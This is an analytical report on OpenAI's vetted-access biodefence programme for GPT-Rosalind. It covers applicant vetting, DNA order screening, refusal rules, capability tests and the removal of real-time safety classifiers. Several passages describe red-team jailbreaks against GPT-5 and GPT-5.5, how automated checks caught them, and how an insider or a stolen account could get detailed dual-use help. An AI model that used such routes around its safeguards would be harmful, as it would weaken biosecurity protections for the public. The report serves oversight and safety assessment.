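A written proposal is weak evidence of intent, especially now that anyone can have a general AI model draft a technically credible one. Confirmation from other people is harder to fake. For the most dangerous biological tools, Carter and Butchello suggest checking grant documents and contacting a second person at the institution who knows about the project. They note that companies selling synthetic DNA often go further with risky orders and ask for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer.

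OpenAI mentions none of these steps in its introduction to the form or in the system card. For Lakeside Watch, a call to the county health department would take a few minutes and provide better evidence than another 2,500 characters of text. It would make a wholly invented project much harder to sustain, though it would not reveal a dishonest analyst inside the team.

The United States uses a stricter procedure for work with especially dangerous pathogens. Feldman and colleagues write that the Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories to register and appoint responsible officials, and that the Department of Justice carries out security risk assessments that inform decisions about individual staff. OpenAI describes no comparable government check on each person who will use GPT-Rosalind.

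### What applicants cannot find out

Critics can fairly say that applicants know too little about how OpenAI chooses. The application page, the launch announcement, the action plan and the system card leave four gaps:

- Weights: OpenAI describes a strong proposal and gives priority to plans for sharing, but publishes no scoring system.
- Reviewers: It does not name the people who decide, describe their qualifications, or say whether outside experts take part.
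- Deadlines: Teams can apply at any time, but OpenAI sets itself no time limit for a decision.
- Acceptance figures: OpenAI refers to "the quantity of applications we receive" without saying how many it has received or approved.

These gaps matter most to small organisations. A team of nine may spend a week on the application without knowing whether OpenAI accepts half of all proposals or one in a hundred. A large company can spare the time more easily and may already have a contact at OpenAI. By November, according to OpenAI, ordinary institutional applicants for GPT-Rosalind could contact its sales team and track their requests online, but the sponsorship page it published for developers in the spring offered neither option.

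Foreign applicants also face difficulty with identity checks. Under its general rules, OpenAI accepts IDs only from supported countries and territories, and refuses digital ID cards and photocopies. Staff cannot override a result or give further details about it, although some applicants may be able to retry or appeal. One expert Carter and Butchello interviewed thought a person should assess users' information rather than an automated check. OpenAI does have people review GPT-Rosalind applications, but they may be unable to help an honest applicant whose documents fail the automated check.

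In other respects the program suits small teams, which pay nothing for the model and can apply when they are ready. One participant in Carter and Butchello's project stressed that free or cheap access is important for legitimate users, and Rosalind Biodefense gives free access to those OpenAI selects. Without acceptance figures, outsiders cannot tell whether small and foreign teams fare worse. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the number of applications and approvals by region and type of organisation.

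The best argument for secrecy is that disclosure could help impostors. A forger who knew exactly how OpenAI recognises a forged certificate could make a better one, and a dishonest applicant who knew how many publications were enough could apply under the name of someone who had them. OpenAI has good reason to keep such details private.

This argument does not apply to most of the missing information. An impostor gains nothing from learning, for example, that decisions take six weeks or that OpenAI approved 40 of 500 proposals. Naming reviewers could expose them to pressure, but OpenAI could describe their expertise without naming them. Publishing roughly how much each criterion counts might help a dishonest applicant write a more attractive proposal, but OpenAI already tells everyone what a strong proposal contains. The most effective checks against impostors concern facts that are hard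 to fake even when applicants know OpenAI checks them.

A funder can be more open about what it checks. NTI has published the questions it wants funders to consider, including how experienced a laboratory's safety staff are and whether the institution has a good record. It suggests that funders include these questions in their calls for proposals so that applicants can prepare, though knowing the questions would not improve a laboratory's past record.

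Feldman and colleagues are less demanding and deliberately leave review times, appeals and the exact criteria to each company, because companies face different threats and have different resources. That is a reasonable argument against imposing one set of rules on everyone, but each company can still publish its own. Carter and Butchello recommend that platforms hosting biological AI tools use "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria". OpenAI has disclosed the general subjects of its review, but not enough for outsiders to judge whether it applies its criteria consistently.

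### Open sharing and biosecurity

OpenAI encourages teams to share findings early and favours those with a clear plan to do so. This is sensible for Lakeside Watch because other cities could use its code, and publishing the false alarms as well as the successes would help them decide whether to copy the method.

A team that tests DNA order screening is in a harder position. Until companies fix the software, publishing the dangerous sequences it misses would show attackers what to order.

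Carter and Butchello describe a study in *Science* in which Microsoft and its partners examined whether biological AI tools could disguise sequences from screening software. The team concluded that some of its data and tools could help someone evade screening. It published the study but worked with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science to put the risky material under tiered access, which requires people to qualify before they can see it.

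OpenAI's wording allows for such an arrangement, because "maximal public benefit" need not mean publishing everything, and the form has a separate part on biosecurity where a team could explain what it would withhold. But applicants may still have an incentive to promise full release. A team that does so may appear to have a clearer plan than one that would release most of its work and withhold the rest, even if the second team has thought harder about the danger.

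OpenAI already uses a more careful rule for its own publications. In the action plan, it says it will share findings where this does not create "information hazards", meaning risks from spreading the information itself. OpenAI could add the same condition to its request for sharing plans and tell applicants that withholding dangerous details will not count against them.

OpenAI could use the approach of NTI, which tells funders to ask applicants for a pre-publication plan that identifies sensitive information, specifies who must approve its release, and explains how the team will reduce the danger. If an applicant has no plan, the funder should help write one. Researchers should also agree in advance to stop and notify the funder if they find something unexpectedly dangerous. OpenAI would have to adapt these rules, since NTI wrote them mainly for laboratory experiments and is still preparing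 guidance for purely computational work and for biological designs made with AI.

Open sharing is also limited when a tool depends on a restricted model. Lakeside Watch could publish all its code, but a health department in another country could not run the part that calls GPT-Rosalind without its own approval from OpenAI. A better sharing plan would include the cleaned data, the test results and a version of the software that works with an ordinary model, even if that version is less accurate.

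## May 2026: the first sponsored developers and government partners

When OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, it was already supporting what it called "a first set of organizations". According to news coverage, the sponsored developers included Fourth Eon Biosecurity and SecureDNA, which screen orders for synthetic DNA, and SecureBio Detection, which looks for early signs of outbreaks. OpenAI also announced work with three larger institutions: Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development.

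### The named recipients

The evidence is strongest for Fourth Eon because OpenAI's launch announcement describes its work and quotes one of its founders. The Decoder also names SecureDNA, and Tech Times' *OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense Opens GPT-Rosalind to Vetted Partners* (2026) lists all three as developers.

| Organisation | What it is | Planned use of GPT-Rosalind | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Eon Biosecurity | Developer of screening systems; OpenAI does not give its legal form | Analysing DNA sequences and writing threat assessments | Sponsored developer |
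| SecureDNA | Swiss non-profit foundation | DNA screening | Sponsored developer |
| SecureBio Detection | Division of a US non-profit | Not specified by Tech Times | Sponsored developer |
| Lawrence Livermore | US Department of Energy laboratory | Helping to design and evaluate medical countermeasures | Government partners |
| Johns Hopkins APL | Research laboratory of a private university | Screening altered enzymes | Probably government partners |
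| CEPI | International non-profit partnership | Speeding up vaccine development | Probably government partners |

OpenAI may have sponsored other developers at launch. It said the first group's work ranged from prevention and early detection to "societal resilience" and medical countermeasures, but the three named developers cover only prevention and early detection. The names also come from the launch and the two weeks after it, so they exclude any developers OpenAI accepted later.

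SecureBio Detection reads all the genetic material in wastewater samples and nasal swabs, a method called metagenomic sequencing. Conventional tests look for viruses chosen in advance, while this method can also detect a virus that nobody thought to look for, including an engineered one. The hard part is deciding which of the many unfamiliar sequences in a sample deserve attention, and a model that can analyse sequences and search the literature might help.

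### What launch support might include

OpenAI promised developers launch support, which could mean engineers who help connect a product to GPT-Rosalind, advice on testing, or publicity. Fourth Eon received at least publicity, since OpenAI featured it in the announcement. OpenAI asks applicants with an existing product what support would make the product more useful, so the help may vary by team.

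In 2026, SecureBio Detection received $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI's commercial company. SecureBio plans to use the grant to expand its monitoring and get results faster. The grant is separate from the support SecureBio receives through Rosalind Biodefense, and it pays for things that access to a model cannot replace, such as collecting and sequencing samples.

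### How companies screen DNA orders

A DNA synthesis company makes DNA to order. A scientist sends it a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four chemical units of DNA, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Some laboratories make their own DNA with a benchtop machine. A vaccine team can therefore obtain a single viral gene without handling the virus.

The same convenience could help an attacker who has no sample of a dangerous pathogen. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, describes the technology as fundamental to American biotechnology but open to accidental or deliberate misuse. A language model can give an attacker advice but not physical material, so a company that refuses a dangerous order can stop someone whom a model has already helped.

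Companies can screen both the customer and the order. To screen the customer, they ask who is buying and whether the buyer has a legitimate use for the DNA, a process that resembles OpenAI's own vetting. To screen the order, they use software to examine the sequence.

The usual software compares the order with a database of genes from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and flags close matches. A staff member then examines the flagged order and may ask the customer to explain it. This method is fast, and the reviewer can see which known sequence triggered the flag. But dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, so a match may be weak evidence of danger.

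Function-based screening tries to predict what the DNA would do. Many genes contain the instructions for a protein, and a protein's shape largely determines its function. Two proteins can have similar shapes and do the same job even when their sequences have little in common. Software can predict the shape or activity of the protein an ordered gene would produce and compare it with that of a known toxin, for example.

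The difference is like that between a plagiarism checker, which finds copied sentences, and a human reader, who may notice that an essay makes someone else's argument in new words.

### Why new designs make function matter

Comparing sequences by similarity works well for natural threats because evolution modifies existing genes, so a newly discovered natural toxin often has relatives in the database of known sequences. AI design tools can produce proteins without close relatives, so the database may contain nothing similar. The Microsoft study examined this weakness and led its team to put some material under tiered access.

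The concern extends beyond single proteins. Guerra (2026) writes in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that scientists have recently shown AI can help produce novel viruses, and calls for several layers of defence before these abilities advance. Order screening would be one of those layers.

Function-based screening should supplement similarity screening, not replace it. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices creating known threats, and a sequence database is best at catching those. Predicting function matters more for the new threats covered by the Critical threshold.

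Predictions of function can also be wrong. A protein that looks harmless by itself may be dangerous in a particular virus, and one that resembles a toxin may be a disabled version intended for a vaccine. Developers have few examples of dangerous new designs to learn from, and creating more would be risky. If the software flags too many orders, staff may start approving them without much thought, and legitimate customers will wait longer for their DNA.

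### What Fourth Eon planned to do

Fourth Eon builds screening for laboratories and companies that handle biological materials, and began with function-based screening of DNA orders. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Gary Abel, said in OpenAI's announcement that the team was excited to test GPT-Rosalind in systems that "analyze sequences and generate detailed threat assessments". The Decoder reported that Fourth Eon and SecureDNA "are using the model for DNA screening", which makes Fourth Eon's work sound more advanced than Abel did, since he described a test and gave no results.

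The threat assessments may be a better use of a language model. Specialised software can compare thousands of sequences quickly, but someone still has to decide what to do about the sequences it flags. For example, a company might receive an order for a gene that resembles part of a bacterial toxin, from a customer who says it is for vaccine research. GPT-Rosalind could look up what scientists know about that part of the toxin, check whether vaccine researchers commonly use it, and draft an explanation for the reviewer, who could then ask the customer a more precise question.

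A convincing explanation can still be wrong, so Fourth Eon would need to test the model's assessments against decisions by experts who had not seen them. It should record how many dangerous orders the model missed, how many harmless orders it flagged and how long reviewers spent on each order, because a tool that produces long reports could improve individual decisions while delaying all of them.

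Confidentiality could be another difficulty. Customers' DNA orders can reveal what they are developing, and any sequence that a screening tool sends to GPT-Rosalind goes to OpenAI's servers. This is especially awkward for SecureDNA, which designed its system to check encrypted orders without seeing their contents. SecureDNA could avoid the problem by using the model to improve its hazard database without giving the model customers' orders.

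Even excellent software protects only the orders that pass through it. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set four goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation:

- More than 80% of providers of synthetic DNA and benchtop machines screen both orders and customers.
- 90% of providers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.
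- Legitimate customers can still get genetic material cheaply and easily.
- Attackers cannot easily find out which providers might let an order through.

Fourth Eon's work mainly serves the second goal, though it could also help with the third by reducing false alarms. The first depends more on law and on whether companies are willing to pay for screening. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*, the US government has designed a workable system for federally funded science, but Congress still needs to extend it to everyone else.

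The fourth goal gives Fourth Eon and SecureDNA a reason not to name companies that let dangerous orders through, even if they report their own systems' overall accuracy.

### Lawrence Livermore, Johns Hopkins APL and CEPI

Lawrence Livermore combines AI, supercomputers, simulation and laboratory tests to design and evaluate medical countermeasures. In such a project, scientists might start with thousands of possible antibodies, use simulations to estimate which will attach to a virus, and make and test only the most promising ones in the laboratory. The results then guide the next round of designs.

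Shankar Sundaram, who directs the laboratory's Bioresilience Incubator, said his team was examining how AI could help scientists interpret data, choose stronger candidates and connect the stages of this process more efficiently. Buntz and Tech Times were less tentative, both writing that Livermore "is pairing" GPT-Rosalind with its supercomputing and simulation work. OpenAI's text describes Livermore's use of AI in general and an exploratory collaboration.

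APL intended to build GPT-Rosalind into a platform for engineering proteins, where it would speed up the screening of mutant enzymes, which means testing many variants to find the useful ones. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and a small change can make one work faster or last longer in the body. A team looking for an enzyme that breaks down a toxin might have thousands of variants, and the model could suggest which to test first.

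OpenAI gave three purposes for APL's platform: treatments, countermeasures and "emerging biothreat characterization", which means finding out what a new threat can do. The last is the most sensitive because an attacker could use some of the same findings that defenders need to counter the threat.

CEPI wanted to use the model for its 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new epidemic threat. OpenAI said this included the Ebola outbreak then under way in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The World Health Organization had declared the outbreak an international emergency on 17 May, 12 days before the launch. Buntz noted that the Bundibugyo strain responsible had no licensed vaccine.

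GPT-Rosalind might help CEPI compare vaccine candidates or find relevant results from work on other Ebola strains. It can do much less to shorten the time needed to vaccinate volunteers, wait for their immune systems to respond and manufacture doses. CEPI pays other organisations to develop vaccines, and OpenAI did not say whether CEPI's access extended to them.

### How the government route differs

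Government partners request access through a different form from the one developers use for sponsorship. Each partner needs an approved mission, but OpenAI did not say in the announcement who approves it. It might judge each mission itself or accept the decision of the agency's leaders. The second option would be much easier for an agency whose duties are set out in law.

OpenAI groups Livermore, APL and CEPI together when discussing government partners, but does not state which form each one used. Only Livermore is a government laboratory. APL and CEPI may count as "allied partners", which could mean institutions in allied countries or organisations that work with the US government. This affects how OpenAI checks them, because under its June system card only government applicants are exempt from business verification and compliance screening.

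That exemption probably reduces safety only slightly, because the greater danger in a well-known public laboratory is an insider, and business checks would not find one. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before prosecutors charged him. OpenAI should therefore examine an agency's internal controls as carefully as a start-up's.

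OpenAI had also worked with some of these institutions before the launch. Buntz reported that the company had already deployed its models at the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia national laboratories and had a $200 million pilot project with the Defense Department. It was also preparing to give access to federal agencies that work on public health. Earlier work with a laboratory gives OpenAI better evidence about the laboratory's security than a form could, and it also gives OpenAI a commercial reason to keep the laboratory as a customer.

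### What the first choices suggest about selection

Judging by the named recipients, OpenAI seems to have favoured organisations already established in biosecurity. SecureBio was already testing OpenAI's models for biological risk, and OpenAI had paid for its evaluation of GPT-5.5. The larger institutions were also established in the field. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), lists a Shankar Sundaram among its contributors. In September, Johns Hopkins APL (2026) hosted a biodefence conference for government and industry leaders.

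SecureBio has a potential conflict of interest because one division accepts help from OpenAI while another evaluates OpenAI's models. The two divisions have separate leaders and budgets, and the evaluators published serious concerns about GPT-5.5 while the OpenAI Foundation was still considering the grant. This is good evidence that the prospect of money did not stop them from criticizing OpenAI, but it does not rule out that they could gradually become more lenient.

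Financial backing from OpenAI does not seem to have been enough to put a company in the launch group. The Miami Herald mentions two biosecurity start-ups that OpenAI backed, Valthos and Red Queen Bio, but neither is among the named recipients. They may not have wanted sponsorship, or they may have had access another way.

Six organisations are too few to establish a preference, and they are a poor sample because OpenAI announced them on the same day that it invited public applications. It must have chosen them some other way, mostly from organisations it already knew or could easily find. A company launching a sensitive program also has good reason to publicise its most reputable partners first.

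Biosecurity is also a small field, so selecting only for technical skill might still have produced several of the same names. To separate skill from connections, outsiders would need to compare accepted and rejected applicants of similar quality. The outcome for a team like Lakeside Watch, with a sound project and no previous contact with OpenAI, would be better evidence than the selection of another well-known laboratory.

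## June 2026: what the model will answer and how dangerous OpenAI judged it

Five days after announcing Rosalind Biodefense and its first partners, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, to approved users. OpenAI described how it differs from the public models in a system card dated 3 June 2026. On most of the published tests, it is at best a little better than GPT-5.5, the general model it is based on. The bigger change is that it will answer more questions about advanced biology. OpenAI trained it to do so, left out the automated check that can stop a dangerous answer on its widely available models, and relied mainly on vetting to keep out people who would misuse it.

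### What the model answers and what it refuses

OpenAI changed the rules on refusing when it trained GPT-5.5 further to make GPT-Rosalind-5.5. In the system card for GPT-5, an earlier flagship, OpenAI set two rules for biology: the model should refuse all requests for help with weaponization and never give detailed, practical help on dual-use subjects. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 has the corresponding safeguards. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI kept the rule on weaponization and, in effect, dropped the one on dual-use subjects.

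For example, if a vaccine researcher asks how viruses enter cells, both models should explain it. If the researcher describes a virus culture that keeps dying and asks what went wrong, GPT-5.5 should answer only in general terms, while GPT-Rosalind-5.5 should go through the procedure and suggest what to change. If someone asks how to get a dangerous DNA order past a company's screening, both should refuse.

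The remaining rule covers "malicious requests that would meaningfully enable biological weaponization", so it depends on the model detecting malice. Malice is easy to detect when someone asks outright for a weapon, but much harder when an attacker describes a failed culture without saying what it is for.

OpenAI's conditions of use also prohibit more than this rule does. OpenAI bars approved users from dangerous gain-of-function research, but it doesn't say in the system card whether the model should refuse to help a scientist who plans such an experiment for sincere reasons. If the model treats the request as ordinary advanced biology, the ban depends on the scientist's compliance and on OpenAI's later monitoring.

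OpenAI changed little outside biology. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 received the same general safety training as GPT-5.5 and should still refuse to help with malware or stolen passwords.

### Doing without real-time blocking

OpenAI's widely available models are also protected by the two-stage check that OpenAI ran on ChatGPT agent, in case refusal training fails. OpenAI applied this check to all use of GPT-5's reasoning models, covering users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

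OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 give some idea of how much the automated checks add to the model's training. On difficult prompts written by experienced testers with relevant doctorates, the main reasoning model responded safely 92.1% of the time through its training alone. OpenAI needed the checks for the other 7.9%. In a separate exercise, 19 testers with biology doctorates spent about 380 hours looking for jailbreaks and reported 46. OpenAI judged that three of these reports contained specific information that would be useful in developing a bioweapon, and that its automated check would have blocked all three.

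A larger exercise on the testing platform Gray Swan produced 277 good jailbreak reports from 28,367 attempts. OpenAI examined 60 examples and found that the check would have stopped 58. The other two were grading errors.

The evidence from GPT-5.5 is more relevant, because GPT-Rosalind-5.5 started from that model. OpenAI found that persistent experts could get past GPT-5.5's own training against biological misuse. The reasoning classifier identified the most serious jailbreaks, and the version OpenAI launched blocked the severe cases that OpenAI had verified. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has no such check. OpenAI also reports no test of whether the extra training weakened the model's refusals to help with weaponization, a reasonable worry when a company trains a model to refuse less.

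SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters off. Both consistently recognised high-risk requests and declined to give in-depth practical help. But SecureBio did not systematically test jailbreaks, and OpenAI had not trained those versions to answer advanced dual-use questions. SecureBio also found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a later general model, occasionally gave potentially hazardous information when the API's safeguards were off, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations.

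OpenAI does not explain why it left out the blocking, but false alarms are a likely reason. The check had often flagged safe content in OpenAI's tests on difficult examples, and a company such as Fourth Eon, which analyses suspicious DNA sequences, might trigger it constantly.

OpenAI could have narrowed the check to weaponization instead of removing it. Its earlier Life Science Research Special Access Program relaxed the limits on dual-use answers but still blocked help with weaponization. When it worked correctly, a check limited to weaponization would withhold only answers that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 should refuse to give anyway. The drawback would be legitimate answers blocked by mistake, and OpenAI could have measured how often this happened to approved users. Without that figure, the decision to remove the whole check is hard to justify.

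Removing the blocking makes a mistake in vetting more serious. Suppose OpenAI approves a company, and one of its technicians wants to misuse the model. With GPT-5.5, the technician would have to get past both the refusals and the blocking to get detailed dual-use help. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 gives such help by design, so the technician needs only a plausible question. For weaponization, one refusal rule remains, and if it fails, the technician reads the answer before anyone at OpenAI can react. The same is true of someone who steals an approved scientist's account.

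In OpenAI's favour, far fewer people can use GPT-Rosalind than ChatGPT, and OpenAI knows which organisation each of them belongs to. An anonymous attacker can try thousands of jailbreaks and open a new account after a ban, but an approved scientist who tried this would risk their job and their employer's access. Vetting therefore probably greatly reduces the number of attempts, but it doesn't make an individual attempt harder.

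### Six tests of dangerous ability

OpenAI used six tests to judge how dangerous the model might be in biology. In four, the model answers questions about laboratory work, and in the other two it does technical work on proteins or DNA. The comparison figures for human experts below come from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, because the card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 omits them. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 run with roughly ten times as much computing per question.

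| Test | Size | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Comparison level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 questions | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.73% | Experts: 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 52 procedures, 156 questions | 53.31% | 44.1% | 49.58% | 80th-percentile expert: 36.4% |
| Biorisk knowledge | Not published | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.67% | Experts: 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions in the GPT-5.5 card | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.34% | Median expert: 22.1% |
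| Protein-binding prediction | 43 proteins, 492 binding sites | 3.13% | 0.4% | 0.0% | Level of concern: 50% |
| DNA design | 11 proteins, 550 prompts | 13.64% | 13.82% | 16.5% | Level of concern: 80% |

For ProtocolQA, testers insert a serious error into a published laboratory procedure. The model receives the altered procedure and its disappointing result, then writes its own explanation of how to correct the error. OpenAI also gave the test to 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience.

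TroubleshootingBench is harder to pass by remembering the scientific literature. Scientists wrote down procedures they had personally used, and they had to substantially change several steps of any procedure taken from a publication. For each procedure, they wrote three questions about realistic mistakes, such as mixing a sample in the wrong way. The test is meant to measure tacit knowledge, which a novice usually lacks. Twelve other experts took it, and OpenAI set its warning level at the group's 80th percentile score.

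The biorisk test is multiple choice and covers every stage of creating a biological threat. Its questions were chosen to be hard for people outside the field or without hands-on experience. OpenAI scores the model's consensus answer over 32 attempts. The virology questions come from SecureBio, can include images, and may have several correct options.

In the protein test, the model is given five similar proteins that specialised software has predicted will attach to a particular spot on a target. Only one did so in the laboratory, and the model has to identify it using a computer, a browser and three-dimensional structures. OpenAI calls this protein a "gain of function" variant, but here the term means only that it attaches to the target, not that it makes a pathogen more dangerous.

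GPT-Rosalind-5.5 succeeded on only 3.13% of the problems in this test, even with four attempts at each. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and the older GPT-5.4 scored 3.46%, so the result is weak evidence of a new ability. All three scores are far below the 20% that a person could get by guessing if they knew that exactly one protein worked. OpenAI doesn't tell the model how many work, which makes guessing much less useful.

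OpenAI set its level of concern at 50% because errors accumulate over a project. If three steps in a row each work half the time, all three succeed one time in eight, compared with about once in 33,000 tries if each works 3.13% of the time.

In the DNA test, the model gets a random stretch of 3,000 DNA letters and must redesign it so that a given transcription factor, a protein that helps turn genes on or off, attaches to it strongly. Other software scores the result against a design from Ledidi, a free program. OpenAI would worry if the model won 80% of the time, because the model would then be adding something that existing tools can't provide.

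### Three scores below GPT-5.5, not one

OpenAI wrote that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 on all of these tests except virology, but OpenAI's tables show that the model also scored lower on ProtocolQA and DNA design.

The two differences are about one question out of 108 on ProtocolQA and one prompt out of 550 on DNA design, and chance could easily explain either. GPT-5.5 Pro, with ten times the computing, also scored slightly below ordinary GPT-5.5 on ProtocolQA. OpenAI's statement is defensible if "met" means "roughly matched", but OpenAI publishes no margins of error for judging when two scores count as equal.

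The mistake makes the model look slightly more capable than the tables do, so it doesn't hide a danger. It matters more as a sign of how carefully OpenAI checked a document outsiders have to rely on.

The virology gap is larger, at 2.5 percentage points, which is about nine questions if the test still has 350. OpenAI says it did not specifically train the model on virology or on creating biological threats. The lack of such training would also explain why GPT-5.5 Pro beat GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on four of the six tests.

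### Why OpenAI chose High and not Critical

OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.5 High in biology, the level at which a model could help a novice create a known threat. A lower rating for the same model after more biology training would have been strange.

The test results also support the rating. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored far above OpenAI's expert warning level on TroubleshootingBench, and its virology score was more than double the median expert's. It also passed the 80% expert level on biorisk knowledge, as GPT-5.5 Pro had but GPT-5.5 had not. Human experts did clearly better only on ProtocolQA. A novice could consult the model somewhat as they would an experienced colleague, at least about problems they could describe in writing.

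Some of the improvement may come from fewer refusals instead of greater knowledge, because a model that declines to answer a test question can get a low score even if it knows the answer. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported the biorisk test results in two ways, one of which counted refusals as correct answers. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, it reported one score for each model and didn't say how it had treated refusals. The Preparedness Framework calls for testing a version that hardly ever refuses, so OpenAI may have accounted for the effect of refusals.

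The model would reach Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could engineer or make a threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI does not explain how each test relates to these conditions. The protein and DNA tests are the most relevant, because someone creating a new threat would need to predict or design what biological molecules do. The model scored far below the level of concern on both.

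That makes a rating below Critical reasonable, but the evidence is narrow because each test covers one small design problem. An expert could also use specialised software for the parts the model does badly and ask the model for help with the rest. None of the six tests connects the model to laboratory equipment, so they offer only indirect evidence about the second condition. The best of this evidence is that the model often picks the wrong protein, so it would probably struggle to complete a whole project alone.

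### Who approved the safeguards

The Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal review committee, approved the safeguards plan for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. It found that the plan "sufficiently mitigates the associated risks of severe harm". Under the Preparedness Framework, the group could also have asked for more tests of the safeguards or recommended stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the committee's members for one-year terms, so the committee is not independent of the company. The system card doesn't name the person who made the final decision to release the model, or mention any disagreement.

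OpenAI published the committee's conclusion without the evidence for it. The framework requires an internal report on how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. OpenAI published a summary of this report for GPT-5, including failure rates for the model's training and the automated checks. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, it described the safeguards but gave no test results. The committee may have seen such results, but outsiders can't judge whether they justified relying so heavily on vetting.

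### What the tests leave out

None of the six tests measures whether the model helps a real person do anything. This is a serious gap because the High threshold is about what novices can achieve with help. The tests may exaggerate the danger, since a novice may not know which question to ask, may leave out an important detail, or may understand the advice but lack the manual skill to follow it.

The tests may also understate how much the model could help an attacker. Each question stands alone, whereas OpenAI expects attackers to probe a model persistently. Over a long series of exchanges, the model could correct an attacker's misunderstandings and adapt its advice to each new result. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model might do, because users may find better ways to draw out its abilities.

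A controlled experiment would give a better answer. Researchers could give the model to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers with basic scientific training, then compare how many in each half succeed at harmless laboratory tasks. OpenAI lists laboratory studies among the "deep dives" that can check its automated tests, but under the framework the Safety Advisory Group decides whether to ask for one. OpenAI reports no such study of GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

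It also doesn't report any outside testing of this model. For GPT-5.5, both SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran tests before release. CAISI received a version with fewer biological refusals, probably the closest thing to GPT-Rosalind-5.5 that an outside body had examined. It tested whether the models could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security, and found no broad increase in ability over a version of GPT-5 that didn't refuse. This result is mildly reassuring, but the tests came before OpenAI's extra training in biology.

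Experts matter more here than the High threshold suggests, because the people OpenAI admits to GPT-Rosalind are mostly trained scientists. In its work on GPT-5, OpenAI identified a second danger, that a model could help experts create, modify and use known threats. SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.5's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning was still "a critical biosecurity consideration", even though the model usually steered dual-use questions towards safer answers. The novice tests are most useful for deciding whether to keep the public out. To assess the risk from the people it admits, OpenAI would need to know how much faster or further a skilled biologist could go with the model, and it has published no measurement of that.

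All six tests concern biology, although the rating also covers chemical weapons. OpenAI prioritizes biology because it thinks biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the biology results to rate both kinds of threat.

### Small gains in ability and a larger change in refusals

OpenAI also tested the model on work it wants scientists to do. The figures are in the system card and in OpenAI's announcement of the model, *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026). A token is a short piece of text, and a model that uses fewer tokens usually answers faster and more cheaply.

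| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | Designing and judging possible drugs | 27.5% | 25.1% | 7.2% fewer |
| GeneBench | Long analyses of genetic and other biological data | 21.6% | 20.4% | 31% fewer |
| LifeSciBench | Tasks drawn from researchers' work | 63.4% | 58.8% | About 3% more |
| LabWorkBench | How changes to a procedure affect the result | 63.2% | 55.8% | 5.3% fewer |

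The improvements are real but modest. On GeneBench, the saving in tokens is more impressive than the 1.2-point gain in accuracy, and both models still fail almost four times out of five. In medicinal chemistry, the model gets little more than a quarter of the answers right, though OpenAI calls its performance "industry-leading".

The model's largest gain on the four benchmarks is 7.4 points, on LabWorkBench, and its largest on the six risk tests is 9.2 points, on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI presents the first as a benefit and the second as a possible danger, but both tests largely measure how well the model understands why laboratory procedures succeed or fail. Help of this kind is the hardest to give to scientists without also making it useful to attackers.

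The change in refusals probably matters more to an approved scientist than any of these scores. If GPT-5.5 answers a virologist's question only in general terms, a model that answers it in detail is much more useful than one that is two points better at chemistry. OpenAI does not measure this benefit. It could have reported how many legitimate and how many dangerous questions each model refused, which would have shown what users gained from the new rules and what risk came with them.

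OpenAI promised in its biodefence action plan to measure "both sides of the ledger", meaning the risk of misuse and the benefit to defenders. The tests in the system card begin to measure the risk. As for the benefit, OpenAI does not describe any of the four benchmarks as a test of biodefence tasks, such as spotting an outbreak in sewage data or assessing a suspicious DNA order.

It is unclear how much biodefence teams need a specialised model. GPT-Rosalind's lead over the general models was small and was unlikely to last, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced a new flagship on 9 July, five weeks later. A team might have done almost as well with a general model that refused less. OpenAI could test this by giving some approved teams GPT-Rosalind and others a general model with the same relaxed refusals, then comparing their results on the same defensive task.

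## June 2026: access controls, monitoring and revocation after approval

Once OpenAI approves an organisation for GPT-Rosalind, the organisation manages its own users, and OpenAI monitors for misuse. There is no real-time blocking, so these controls have to deal with dishonest employees and stolen accounts.

### What the approved organisation must do

In its June system card, OpenAI tells customers to limit access to GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to authorised users with a legitimate need. The customer has to decide who those users are, because only the customer knows what each employee is working on.

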